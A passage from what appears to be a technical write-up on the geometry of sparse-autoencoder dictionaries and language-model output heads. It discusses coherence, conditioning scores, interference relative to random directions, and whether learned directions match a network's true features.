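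Opposed pairs probably don't explain Pythia's high conditioning score. Each exact pair adds 0.025 to the score of a group of 80, so about three pairs per group would account for the whole excess over random directions. But the signed autoencoder also scored 0.183, and it doesn't require such pairs.

### Overlaps in language-model output heads

A language model's output head has one row for each token in its vocabulary, and the model scores a token by taking the inner product of its row with the final activation vector. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treated tokens as features, scaled these rows to length one, and measured the overlaps between them in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families. They found an average squared overlap of roughly 1/d, but they describe the data as quite noisy and did not fit a line to them.

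This shows that the rows spread over most of the dimensions. If they all lay in a subspace of r dimensions, the average would be at least about 1/r, by the total-overlap inequality. No row has length zero, so the head represents every token, and there are far more tokens than dimensions.

An average squared overlap of 1/d doesn't show that training has found a good packing, because random directions have the same average. For 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, the lowest possible average is only 1.5% below the random one. The average also doesn't limit the coherence. If the 50,000 tokens shared 25,000 random directions, two tokens to each, the average would rise by only about 1.5%, but the coherence would be 1.

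The spread of the overlaps is a better measure of packing than their average. In toy networks trained by Liu and colleagues, the overlaps between well-represented features varied much less than those between random directions, especially when all features were about equally common, so the networks had moved towards an equiangular tight frame. We cannot tell from an average of 1/d whether language models do the same.

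The rows of an output head are also probes, in the sense of Garg and colleagues, because they read the activation vector. Probes can be nearly orthogonal even when the directions they read are not. In addition, a token is only a proxy for a feature.

### Other measurements of learned dictionaries

Borobia and colleagues compared 40 released matrices with random ones of the same shape. Of the released matrices, 24 were sparse-autoencoder dictionaries and 16 were output matrices from the feedforward layers of a language model. For each matrix, they calculated the least interference that any linear probes could achieve, relative to the theoretical floor. Random matrices practically reach this floor, but the released ones were 0.55% to 20% above it. The difference was larger in the worst case. The released matrices took 4 to 40 fewer active features than random ones to reach the point where there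 is certain to be a feature on which every linear readout fails.

Autoencoders trained on a copy of a model with random weights gave dictionaries only 0.38% to 0.65% above the floor in all ten layers compared. Most of the excess in the released dictionaries therefore comes from what the models have learned, not from fitting an autoencoder.

All these excesses are small compared with the 78% by which Pythia's conditioning score exceeds the random value. The two measurements aren't directly comparable, because they use different dictionaries and Borobia and colleagues allow the best possible probes. Still, one would expect this contrast if overlap is concentrated among directions that respond to the same inputs, as it was for related words in the networks of Prieto and colleagues.

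Some papers report that their dictionaries pass a coherence test. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) requires μ to be below 1 and k to be below c/μ for a universal constant c, and reports that its autoencoder meets both conditions. The first condition excludes only parallel directions, and the second can't be tested without a value for c, which is close to ½ in the classical theorem.

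*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) plots the overlaps within dictionaries for image models and argues that closely aligned directions are acceptable if they are never active on the same input. This is true for calculating the active directions' coefficients once the support (the set of active directions) is known. But if two directions are nearly identical, an encoder can hardly determine which one is active, even if they are never active together. Nelson and colleagues' condition covers this case because it uses the union of two supports.

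### Learned directions and the network's own features

All these measurements describe a dictionary fitted to a network's activations, and its geometry may differ from that of the network's own features. For Pythia, adding the penalty changed the conditioning score from 0.183 to 0.114 but raised the squared error only from 0.177 to 0.179. The activations therefore constrain the dictionary's geometry only loosely, and the researcher's choice of loss can largely determine whether the dictionary looks well conditioned.

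*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) constrains the dictionary to meet the condition, so that its spark must exceed 2k under the paper's assumptions. This removes one source of ambiguity, but the guarantee would hold even if the network's real features had quite different directions from those in the dictionary.

A dictionary can also be well conditioned because it has learned very little. Random directions score 0.103, better than any of the Pythia dictionaries. Shi and colleagues cite Korznikov and co-authors, who found that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

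Suppose all 4,096 learned directions are real features but the network has many more. Adding directions to a set never lowers its coherence or restricted isometry constants, and never raises its spark. The full set therefore fails every condition that the learned directions fail, and may also fail conditions that they meet.

With artificial data, learned dictionaries can be compared directly with the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, with correlated and hierarchical features and about 34 active at a time. A direction's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.15. They trained several kinds of autoencoder with 4,096 directions, and none recovered the features perfectly. Autoencoders based on matching pursuit reconstructed the activations well by using the overlaps between features,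 without learning the true directions. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which must also reconstruct the activations from smaller parts of its dictionary, reconstructed them poorly but matched the true features best.

No such check is possible in real models, and agreement between dictionaries, such as Peng and colleagues found, is weaker evidence. Nelson and colleagues accept this limit and define identifiability as agreement between runs. If their condition held, such agreement would be more likely, but they do not claim that the learned directions would then match the network's own.
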